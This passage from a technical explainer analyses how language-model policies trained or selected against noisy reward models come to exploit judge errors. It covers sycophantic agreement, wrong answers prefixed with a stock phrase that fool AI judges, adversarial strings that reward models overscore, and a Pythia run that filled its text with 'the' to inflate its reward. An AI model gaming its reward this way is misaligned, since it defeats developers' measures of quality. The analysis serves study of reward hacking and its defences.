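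The effect of the noise can also be measured by evaluating the policy on the objective with true quality in place of the score. The policy's shortfall from the best possible value, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls regret, is again β times its KL divergence from the noiseless optimum. Leaving the bonus aside, that divergence is σ_ε²/(2β²), or 2 nats at β = 0.1, so the shortfall is 0.2 points. The best possible value is also 0.2 points above the reference policy's. The trained policy is therefore no better than the reference policy after the penalty, and it would be worse if the noise had a larger variance than quality. This is a harsh standard, because the penalty is mostly a precaution and a nat of divergence does not necessarily do harm.

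Real training probably wastes less divergence on noise than these formulas suggest. To exploit a frozen error, the policy has to raise the probability of one particular response but not of similar ones. A long response is rarely sampled twice in training, and a neural network tends to generalize from each response to others like it. If similar responses have unrelated errors, much of the frozen noise averages out as fresh noise would. The policy is more likely to exploit frozen errors when the answers are short or the same prompts recur many times.

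Noise in a judge's comparisons can also average out before it reaches the reward model. Aouad and colleagues analyse a case in which a judge compares every pair in a set of responses once, with random errors, and each response's score is its share of wins. As the set grows, the expected quality gap between the top-scoring response and the best one shrinks to zero, because each response takes part in more comparisons and its lucky and unlucky results increasingly offset each other.

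### Random flips of a pass/fail reward

Many tasks have a right answer, and the judge only accepts or rejects each response. True quality is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and a random error flips the verdict. These errors can't average to zero for each response, because the judge can only score a wrong response too high and a correct one too low.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the flips with two rates. The judge accepts a wrong response with probability FP, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability FN, the false-negative rate. Both rates are the same for all responses of the same correctness. The average rewards are

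E[S | correct] = 1 − FN and E[S | wrong] = FP

so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − FP − FN

Statisticians call J Youden's index. If the flips are drawn afresh each time the judge scores a response, only the average reward matters, and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). A noisy judge at β is therefore equivalent to a perfect judge at the larger value β/J.

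Suppose that 20% of reference responses are correct and β is 0.25. A perfect judge multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(4), or 54.6, which raises accuracy to 93%. If the judge flips 20% of its verdicts in each direction, J is 0.6 and the factor falls to exp(2.4), or 11, so accuracy reaches only 73%. The developer can recover the 93% accuracy by lowering β to 0.15.

Accuracy stays at 20% if J is zero and falls if J is negative. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern for GRPO with a KL penalty, although the accuracy at which training settles follows a different formula.

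Cai and colleagues correct the reward instead of β. They replace each verdict S with (S − FP)/J, which gives 1.33 for an acceptance and −0.33 for a rejection in this example. These values average 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, so the optimum is the same as with a perfect judge. The correction makes the updates noisier, especially when J is small. It also has no effect if GRPO normalizes the corrected rewards, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift and scaling. They therefore pass the corrected values to the update without normalizing them.

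Normalization also makes the flips shrink the gap by a larger proportion. Rad and colleagues show that the normalized gap is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At 20% accuracy, the normalized gap is 2.5 with a perfect judge and 1.29 with the noisy judge, or 51% as much. At 90% accuracy, the noisy judge's gap is 41% of the perfect judge's, compared with 60% without normalization.

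If the flips are frozen, a fixed share of wrong responses always passes, and J no longer determines the result. A rule-based checker behaves this way, because it returns the same verdict whenever it sees the same response. The averages that determine the odds are then

m_correct = (1 − FN) · exp(1/β) + FN

m_wrong = FP · exp(1/β) + 1 − FP

The table compares fresh and frozen flips for the same example, with 20% accuracy at the start and β = 0.25.

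| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy with fresh flips | Accuracy with frozen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 0% | 40% | 0.6 | 73% | 89% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 73% | 48% |
| 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 73% | 38% |

Frozen false negatives do little damage because the policy can still produce the correct responses that the judge accepts. Frozen false positives are much worse because the policy can also produce the wrong responses that the judge accepts. As β approaches zero, the policy produces only accepted responses, and its accuracy approaches the share of accepted reference responses that are correct. With 20% flips in each direction, that share is 50%, so lowering β can't raise accuracy above 50%. With fresh flips, a low enough β would bring accuracy close to 100%.

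A checker's mistakes are often not random. Cai and colleagues cite earlier findings that some AI judges accept between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step, and they acknowledge that such errors violate their model. These errors are directional, with the phrase as the trait, and they make wrong responses with the phrase more common than those without it.

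### Noise that is larger for some responses

Some kinds of response are harder to grade than others. A response that agrees about the Great Wall has to invent a reason why it stands out from the Moon, and a judge may rate such inventions less consistently than a plain correction. Suppose that the frozen errors average zero in both groups, but have a standard deviation of σ₁ for agreeing responses and σ₀ for correcting ones. The two noise factors then no longer cancel. If the errors follow bell curves, the odds of agreement grow by

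m₁/m₀ = exp(b/β) · exp((σ₁² − σ₀²) / (2β²))

In Hahami and colleagues' terms, the noise adds σ₁²/(2β) to the effective score of an agreeing response but only σ₀²/(2β) to that of a correcting one. The difference acts as a directional error that doubles each time β halves, whereas a true bonus stays at 0.1 for every β.

The table shows the effect of raising σ₁ from 0.2 to 0.25 while σ₀ stays at 0.2.

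| β | Bonus equivalent to the extra noise | Agreement with the true bonus only | Agreement with the extra noise only | Agreement with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 15.5% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 23% | 25% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 45% | 91% | 99% |

The extra noise has a larger effect than the true bonus once β falls below about 0.11. An audit that compares average scores would not detect the noise, because agreeing and correcting responses of equal quality still have the same average score. The weak-tilt estimate would also predict no change. The exact covariance formula includes the effect, but it depends heavily on a few very high scores that a small sample could easily miss.

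The crossover at 0.11 depends on the bell curve's tails. If each error were either +σ or −σ with equal probability, the extra noise would multiply the odds by 1.6 at β = 0.1 instead of 3.1. The equivalent bonus could never exceed 0.05, the difference between the largest errors in the two groups, so the extra noise would never outweigh the true bonus. Hahami and colleagues expand the effective score into a series in which the term after the variance term, κ₃/(6β²), depends on skewness (κ₃ is the third central moment). If one group's errors include occasional large overestimates, that group gains an advantage even when both groups have the same mean and standard deviation.

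The trait can be quality itself. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and it makes no errors on other responses. If the judge made no errors at all, optimizing against it would raise quality without limit as β approaches zero. With this judge, the optimal policy instead produces almost only mediocre responses whose scores were raised by error, and their quality can't exceed 1.

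Kwa and colleagues consider a slightly different procedure, which keeps only responses above a very high score, and state that the average quality of these responses returns to 0. The limit is actually 1, because better responses within the noisy range still tend to score higher. Their main point still holds, since an error that averages zero at every level of quality can stop quality from improving.

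Hahami and colleagues propose subtracting σ²/(2β) from the score of each response. In the running example at β = 0.1, this lowers the scores of agreeing responses by 0.31 points and those of correcting responses by 0.20, which exactly cancels the noisier group's advantage. The developer has to know σ to make this correction. They suggest estimating it from the disagreement between several reward models, but with five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

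### When noise averages out

Fresh noise doesn't change the optimal policy if the average error is the same for every response to a prompt and the algorithm doesn't cap the scores or divide them by their standard deviation. Fresh pass/fail flips don't meet the first condition because their average error depends on whether the response is correct.

For frozen noise, the average of exp(ε/β) has to be the same at every level of quality, with and without the trait:

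E₀[exp(ε/β) | V, f] = the same constant for all V and f

Each group also has to contain enough responses for its average to be close to this value. A judge can meet the condition at one β and fail it at another. It can meet the condition at every β only if its errors have the same distribution in every group, which is a much stronger requirement than an average error of zero. Even then, the noise averages out only at a fixed β, and independent frozen noise still reduces the gain in quality at a fixed KL divergence.

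## Repeating the calculation for best-of-n sampling

A judge can also improve a model's output without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. Developers also train models on the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2. A larger n optimizes harder against the judge, as a smaller β does in training. Directional and random errors both affect the result. Fresh noise lowers the quality of the selected response, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged in training.

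### The distribution of the selected response

Let U(y) be the score quantile of a response y, meaning the share of reference responses that score no higher than y. Suppose that the first candidate is y. It wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(n−1) when there are no ties. Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the selected response has the distribution

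π_n(y) = π₀(y) · n · U(y)^(n−1)

At n = 16, the weight n · U^(n−1) is 16 for the highest-scoring responses, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 at the median. Responses above the 83rd percentile become more common and the rest become rarer.

The reward-tilted optimum weights each reference response by exp(S/β)/Z, which depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change the result. Its weight on any response also can't exceed n, so a trait that 0.1% of reference responses have can reach at most 1.6% at n = 16, however large the judge's bonus for it.

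### The KL divergence

The divergence from the reference policy is the average of log(n · U^(n−1)) over selected responses. The selected response's quantile has the density n·u^(n−1) on the interval from 0 to 1, and log U averages −1/n under that density. Therefore

KL(π_n ‖ π₀) = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 4.55 at n = 256. Multiplying the number of candidates by 16 adds less than 3 nats.

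The formula is exact if scores vary continuously, so that two candidates never tie. Real models choose from a finite set of responses, and many papers applied the formula to them as if it were exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a model produces one of two answers with equal probability and the judge scores one higher. Best-of-n sampling can at most make the higher-scoring answer certain, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases.

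The error is small if the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the candidates. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ when no response has a probability above δ. If δ is one in a million, this bound is 0.0005 nats at n = 16 and 0.13 nats at n = 256. For prompts with short answers, such as a question about the capital of France, they found a substantial error even when n was about 20.

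### The running example with 16 candidates

Shapira and colleagues prove a covariance theorem for best-of-n sampling that parallels their result for the tilted optimum. For any bounded statistic g of a response, and scores without ties,

E_n[g] − E₀[g] = n · Cov₀(g, U^(n−1))

A behaviour becomes more common if it tends to occur in responses with a high value of U^(n−1). The formula describes the sampling procedure exactly, whereas a trained policy only approximates the tilted optimum. For a trait that is either present or absent, it becomes

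P_n(f = 1) − p = n · p(1 − p) · (u₁ − u₀)

where u₁ and u₀ are the averages of U^(n−1) over reference responses with and without the trait.

In the Great Wall example, p is 10% and b is 0.1. Quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the standard deviation s of scores within each group is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. At n = 16, numerical integration gives u₁ = 0.1044 and u₀ = 0.0578. The shift is 16 × 0.09 × 0.0466, or 6.7 percentage points, which raises the share of selected responses that agree with the mistake from 10% to 16.7%.

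A simpler estimate explains this number. A score x above the average for correcting responses multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(bx/s² − b²/(2s²)), the ratio of the two bell curves at that score. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Setting x to 1.77s makes the first term of the exponent 1.77·b/s, or 0.63. The exact increase in the log-odds is slightly smaller, 0.59, because the second term subtracts more than the variation in winning scores adds back.

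With the same multiplier, the winning score is about 1.77 × 0.28, or 0.50 points, above average. By the regressional formula, half of that, or 0.25 points, is a real improvement in quality. Without noise, s falls to 0.2, quality improves by 0.35 points, and 20.1% of selected responses agree with the mistake.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Expected highest of n standard normal draws | Quality gain with noise | Quality gain without noise | Agreement with noise | Agreement without noise |
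|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 22.5% | 29.9% |

Both quality and sycophancy rise slowly with n. The expected highest draw is at most √(2 log n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to bound what any method of selecting from n candidates can achieve.

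### Fresh noise does harm, and it also dilutes the bias

Fresh noise lowers quality by 0.10 points at n = 16. Unlike training, best-of-n sampling judges each candidate once and returns the one with the highest score, so no later scoring can offset an error that raised its score. If every candidate is a different response, it makes no difference whether the judge would repeat the error when scoring the same response again.

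Best-of-n sampling and training differ more in the earlier pass/fail example, where the judge flips 20% of verdicts in each direction and half of the accepted responses are correct. At n = 16, best-of-n sampling with random tie-breaking almost always returns an accepted response, so its accuracy is 50% and more candidates can't raise it. Training can approach 100% if the flips are fresh. A majority vote of five fresh verdicts on each candidate would raise the limit for best-of-n sampling to 80%.

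In best-of-n sampling, unlike in training at a fixed β, noise also weakens the effect of the bonus, because it widens the spread of scores relative to the bonus. With n = 16, the share of agreeing responses is 20.1% without noise, 16.7% with noise of standard deviation 0.2, and 10.8% with noise of standard deviation 2.

However, a noisier judge is no safer for a given improvement in quality. Noise reduces the quality gain and the rise in the log-odds of agreement by about the same proportion, and so does sampling fewer candidates. With a noiseless judge, sampling 6 candidates improves quality by 0.25 points, and 16.5% of selected responses agree with the mistake. With the noisy judge, it takes 16 candidates to reach nearly the same quality gain and agreement rate.

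### Comparison with the tilted optimum at equal KL divergence

To compare the two methods fairly, β has to be set so that the tilted optimum is also 1.84 nats from the reference policy. That requires a β of 0.149 with frozen noise and 0.106 without noise.

| Method, at 1.84 nats | Quality gain | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, frozen noise | 0.25 | 16.7% |
| Tilted optimum, frozen noise | 0.27 | 17.9% |
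| Best-of-16, no noise | 0.35 | 20.1% |
| Tilted optimum, no noise | 0.38 | 22.2% |

The tilted optimum has the highest expected score of any policy at its divergence, so best-of-n sampling can't beat it on that measure, but the difference is small. Without noise, best-of-16 sampling achieves 92% of the upper limit on quality that Aouad and colleagues prove for this divergence. It also raises sycophancy slightly less than the tilted optimum does, so the choice of method matters much less here than the size of the bonus. Beirami and colleagues likewise found that, in a model with three possible responses, the two methods produced different distributions but nearly the same win rate at a given divergence.

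When the noise is fresh, the formula overstates the divergence of best-of-n sampling, because it also counts divergence in the judge's errors, which are not part of the distribution of responses. The actual divergence of best-of-16 sampling is only about 0.8 nats. At that divergence, the tilted optimum improves quality by about 0.26 points, with 17% agreement, so the two methods are again nearly equal. Fresh noise therefore increases the number of candidates needed for a given improvement, but not the divergence. A developer who plots quality against the formula's value would wrongly conclude that best-of-n sampling gains little quality for its KL divergence.

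### Averaging several judge calls

If the noise is fresh, averaging k scores for each candidate divides its standard deviation by √k. The spread of scores becomes s = √(0.2² + 0.2²/k), and the earlier calculations apply with this smaller s.

| Judge calls per candidate, k | Standard deviation of the averaged noise | Quality gain at n = 16 | Agreement at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 16.7% |
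| 4 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 18.8% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 19.7% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.35 | 20.1% |

Four calls recover about two thirds of the lost quality. They also make the selected responses more sycophantic, because the bonus affects selection more when there is less noise. Divergence rises too, from about 0.8 nats towards 1.84. With frozen noise, every row of the table would be the same as the first.

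With 64 judge calls, scoring 16 candidates four times each gains 0.32 points, and scoring 64 candidates once each gains 0.33, with 19.7% agreement. The difference is too small to justify generating four times as many responses unless each one takes little compute. The larger sample also reaches further into the upper tail of the scores, where a real judge's errors may be worse than they would be under a bell curve.

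### Regret under an imperfect score

Several recent papers ask how badly best-of-n sampling can do without assuming bell curves. They measure its regret, which here means the average true quality of a good comparison policy minus that of the selected responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that, for large enough n and up to a constant factor, regret is at most

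R · C · log(R/D) / n + √(n · D²)

R is the maximum score, and D² is the judge's mean squared error on reference responses. C measures how much more often the comparison policy produces its typical responses than the reference policy does. As n grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain one that the judge badly overscores.

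The second term follows from the weight n · U^(n−1). The average error on selected responses equals the average of the weight times the error over reference responses. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most D times the square root of the average squared weight. The weight averages 1 and never exceeds n, so its average square is at most n.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which regret grows like √(n · D²), apart from logarithmic factors. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves a similar lower bound for systems that may submit several answers and need only one to be right. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

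These bounds describe the worst case, so they are a poor guide to the effect of typical errors. In the running example, D² is 0.041, of which the noise contributes 0.040 and the bonus 0.001. At n = 16, the second term is 0.81 points, but the noise lowers quality by only 0.10, and quality continues to improve as n grows. Mean squared error also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Removing the bonus would barely change the bound, but it would keep sycophancy at 10%.

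n has to balance both terms, and Huang and colleagues show that even the best n can leave more regret than necessary. With a well-chosen n, the upper bound on regret shrinks in proportion to D^(2/3), while the bound for the best possible method shrinks in proportion to D. Their alternative controls the strength of selection with a separate parameter, so generating more candidates doesn't make the bound worse.

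Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring win rate, the share of comparisons with a reference response that the selected response wins. They measure judge error by the share of pairs the judge puts in the wrong order, instead of by mean squared error. With these measures, best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but too large an n can still do harm. To prevent this, they choose at random among the top-scoring candidates, for example the top sixteenth. Drawing more candidates then identifies the top sixteenth more precisely without selecting more extreme scores.

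Their guarantee is also loose for a noisy judge. In the running example, the judge misorders a quarter of pairs, and the bound on the loss in win rate already exceeds 100% at n = 4. The actual loss is modest. Without the bonus, the response selected at n = 16 scores higher than a random reference response 94% of the time and is truly better about 83% of the time.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softer version of the procedure. Soft best-of-n sampling also draws n candidates, but selects candidate i with probability

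exp(Sᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/β)

(Their β is the inverse of the one here.) As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n sampling, and with a very large β it effectively chooses a candidate at random. As n grows with β fixed, the result approaches the tilted optimum. With enough candidates, the exp(b/β) rule therefore applies again, and independent noise, even if fresh, no longer affects a trait's frequency.

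Aminian and colleagues' regret bound for ordinary best-of-n sampling depends on the judge's largest error on any response. Their bound for the soft version uses an exponentially weighted average of the squared errors, which is smaller, but adds a term for not always choosing the highest-scoring response. Softening can therefore help when a judge makes a few very large errors and is unnecessary when its scores are accurate. They tested this with a small language model, treating an AI judge's verdicts as the true quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n sampling deteriorated at large n, and the soft version deteriorated less.

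For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the outcome as a competition between the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect responses. Even when both sets of scores are bell-shaped, more candidates can eventually reduce accuracy if the scores of incorrect responses vary enough. Similarly, a trait can become more common as n grows if the scores of responses with that trait vary more. In the earlier example, the judge gives agreeing responses no bonus but scores them more noisily (a standard deviation of 0.25 against 0.2). Best-of-16 sampling then raises agreement only from 10% to 12.9%, less than the bonus does, but agreement approaches 100% as n grows.

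## When rare, extreme scoring errors take over

The errors in the earlier calculations were mostly a few tenths of a point, on responses that the reference policy produces fairly often. A judge may also make much larger errors on responses that almost never appear, such as giving full marks to text that contains an odd string of characters. The exp(b/β) rule still applies, but the result changes far more abruptly with β.

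### The takeover condition

Suppose that a type of response has probability p under the reference policy, and that the judge scores it b points above all other responses, which score equally. Its odds at the reward-tilted optimum are

p / (1 − p) · exp(b/β)

The type fills half the policy when these odds equal 1, so the bonus it needs is

b = β · log((1 − p) / p)

Suppose the reference policy can't solve a problem. Almost all of its responses score 0, but one in a million is a wrong answer that the judge scores as perfect, so the bonus is 1. At the optimum, these misjudged answers make up 0.015% of responses at β = 0.2, about 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. The share rises from 10% to 90% over a narrow range, as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062.

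| Reference probability of the type | Bonus needed at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| One in a million | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| One in a billion | 2.07 | 1.04 | 0.52 |

Rarity gives limited protection because p enters through a logarithm. A type that is a thousand times rarer needs a bonus only 6.9β larger.

If the scores of ordinary responses vary, the policy can also gain by favouring the highest-scoring ones. The rare type then has to beat their effective score, β · log E₀[exp(S/β)], instead of their average. In the Great Wall example at β = 0.1, the effective score is 0.4 points above the average, so a one-in-a-million type with a uniform score would have to score 1.78 points above the average instead of 1.38.

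Best-of-n sampling is much less vulnerable because it can only select a response it has drawn. It would need about 690,000 candidates to return the one-in-a-million type half the time.

### Extremal Goodhart

The takeover is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches unusual responses for which a higher score no longer indicates higher quality. Suppose that a reward model's scores for ordinary responses are normally distributed, and that one response in a million is gibberish scoring six standard deviations above the average. Gibberish then makes up 3% of responses scoring more than four standard deviations above the average, and 78% of those scoring more than five. A higher score therefore indicates a better response up to about four standard deviations, as the regressional formula predicts, but usually indicates gibberish beyond that.

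An audit of ordinary outputs would miss the problem. A sample of 1,000 reference responses has a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-million type, and raising that chance to 95% takes about three million responses. The type also barely affects the judge's average error. With a bonus of 1, it adds 0.000001 to the mean squared error, which is 0.041 in the running example. At β = 0.05, the weak-tilt formula predicts that the type's share will rise to about 0.002%, but it actually rises to 99.8%.

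Training can also miss the type, because an algorithm reinforces only the responses it samples. A run that draws 256,000 responses has about a 23% chance of producing a one-in-a-million type at least once, if the type's probability doesn't change before it first appears. But a single sample can matter. If one response in a GRPO group of eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, its normalized score is 2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size.

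The type's probability may also rise before the policy first produces it. If partial versions already earn slightly higher scores, training makes them more common, which makes more extreme versions likely enough to sample. An error that training can reach gradually from ordinary text is therefore more dangerous than an equally large error on an isolated string.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

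The takeover condition treats the bonus as fixed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues consider scores without an upper limit, where the rarest responses can have enormous errors. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number t,

exp(t·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. Human height is light-tailed and wealth is heavy-tailed. If two random people have a combined height of 4 metres, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined wealth of a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

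If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an average score above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. Kwa and colleagues construct one by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of scores above it to c/t. The relative probabilities on each side of the threshold stay the same. The responses above the threshold score more than t, so they add about c points or more to the average. The divergence is approximately

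(c/t) · log((c/t) / P₀(S > t))

As t grows, the first factor shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product approaches zero.

The table sets c to 10 and compares a power law, P₀(S > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, P₀(S > t) = exp(−t). Every policy in the table gains about 10 points or more.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, power law (nats) | KL divergence, exponential tail (nats) |
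|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, Z, the average of exp(S/β), is infinite at every β, so the objective has no maximum and the reward-tilted optimum doesn't exist.

The argument also applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text. A policy can reweight complete texts by their scores, and a suitable set of next-token probabilities produces the same reweighted distribution.

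Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but on rare occasions it produces a response with an extremely high score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can barely change when the divergence is close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, its average therefore stays near or below the reference policy's while the average score rises without limit. They call this complete failure to improve catastrophic Goodhart, though the responses need not be worse on average than before.

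### Why light-tailed, independent error is safer

Frozen error that is independent of quality normally cancels out at the optimum, so average quality can keep rising as β falls. The cancellation fails if the average of exp(ε/β) is infinite, as it is for heavy-tailed error at every β. For error with an exponential tail, the average is finite only when β is above a threshold. Quality can therefore keep rising as β approaches zero only if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, like that of a bell curve.

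Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast for a procedure that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and one response is 10 points better than another. The better response is only about 3% more likely to pass with the power-law error, so selection hardly favours quality, but it is about 22,000 times more likely to pass with the exponential error.

They also simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 candidates. In most cases, the standard deviation of quality was twice that of the error. With normally distributed error, quality kept rising. With lognormal or Student-t error, both heavy-tailed, quality rose and then fell, with the decline starting at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six cases. With Lévy-distributed error, which has even heavier tails, quality never rose noticeably.

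### The independence assumption

The reassuring results assume that error is independent of quality, though high-scoring policies with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy can exist without that assumption. Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds for real errors. They think quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments most likely because high-error responses have features that make them worse. They acknowledge that heavy tails could also explain the fall, since a better search might find them in open reward models, or the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

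Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse dependent errors. If quality and error follow a joint bell curve with covariance c, selecting for a very high score s raises expected quality by about

s · (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_ε² + 2c)

The correlation between score and quality is positive whenever quality varies more than error, but it can be negative if error varies more. For example, suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, error has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two have a correlation of −0.83 because the judge overscores bad responses. Each extra point of score then comes with a third of a point less quality on average. An audit of ordinary responses would reveal this problem, since their score and quality would already have a correlation of −0.29.

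Dependence is harder to detect if it appears only in the tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the worst responses have the largest errors and the errors follow a power law. With one choice of parameters, their formula gives an average quality of 0.0001 among responses that score above 100, compared with 1 before selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024) prove that quality can fall without limit even when the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, provided its tail is thickest for the worst responses. They also estimate that, for thick-tailed errors, keeping less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive even if score and quality have a correlation of 0.99.

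### Measurements of reward-model tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both are now several generations old. They compared the models' scores with normal and exponential distributions, and used the Hill estimator to estimate the thickness of the tail from the largest scores.

On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores were close to normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Sequences generated by Llama 2 7B-chat are closer to what a policy would produce. On 16,000 of these, Starling's scores looked light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that its errors are light-tailed too.

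They also searched for token sequences that Starling overscored, using a method developed for attacking language models. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, but its log-probability under that model was −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. By the takeover condition, this sequence would make up half of the policy's outputs only at a β below about 0.002. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones.

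Later tests mostly gave similar results. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, gave to a small model's work on competition mathematics problems. In nine further samples, the top 20% of scores fitted the tail of a bell curve, although the rest of each distribution was irregular. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* also describes common open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But in its experiments, the upper tail of the scores became heavier when a policy was trained to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

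Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tail index of scores from a toxicity classifier rather than a reward model. The index is positive for heavy tails and about zero for exponential ones. Adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. The classifier's probabilities also appeared heavy-tailed, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2 for four language models, because many were crowded near the upper limit of 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the indices lay between −0.18 and 0. According to Zhou, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index between two models takes at least 31,400 prompts per model when the top 5% of scores count as the tail.

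*Best-of-Tails* (2026) handles bounded scores differently, by applying the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − score) for each prompt. This measures how scores thin out near the maximum. The estimate is useful for choosing among candidates, but it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring responses deserve their scores.

None of these tests can rule out that rare, extreme errors will take over. A sample of 16,000 responses has only a 1.6% chance of including a type of response that occurs once in a million, and a light tail among the other responses is no evidence that such a type doesn't exist.

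### Where training ends

The policies in the heavy-tail theorem exist, but training may not find them. With the power law above, a score over 10,000 occurs once in a trillion reference responses, so a run that starts from the reference policy would almost certainly never sample one. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They think it more likely that score and divergence both grow, in which case quality could improve.

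They are more pessimistic about runs that hold the divergence at a target. If a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits, then at a fixed divergence it can exploit larger errors only by giving up some quality or exploiting errors less often. Once the errors are very large, giving up quality lowers the score much less than exploiting errors less often does.

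To test this, the researchers trained Pythia 1B with PPO and a KL target of 0.5 nats. They used a reward model's scores as true quality and added a heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times the word "the" appeared. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the reward exceeded a billion. The researchers chose the error to produce this effect and note that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

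The heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply to bounded scores, because no response can score arbitrarily high. A rare type of response can still take over, since a bonus of 1 was enough in the earlier example, but the bound limits how rare that type can be. On a scale from 0 to 1, the odds of a type can grow by a factor of at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, a type that starts out rarer than about one in 22,000 can't make up half of the policy's responses. At β = 0.05, the limit is one in 485 million, so the bound protects much less as β falls. Clipping can also distort a reward whose extreme values are real. For instance, it could give a trading system the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

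Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* proposes, can also help because Rényi divergence penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio under the reference policy. Moving 1% of the policy onto a one-in-a-million type produces 0.08 nats of KL divergence but 4.6 nats of order-2 Rényi divergence. The paper proves that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

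### When noise becomes a direction

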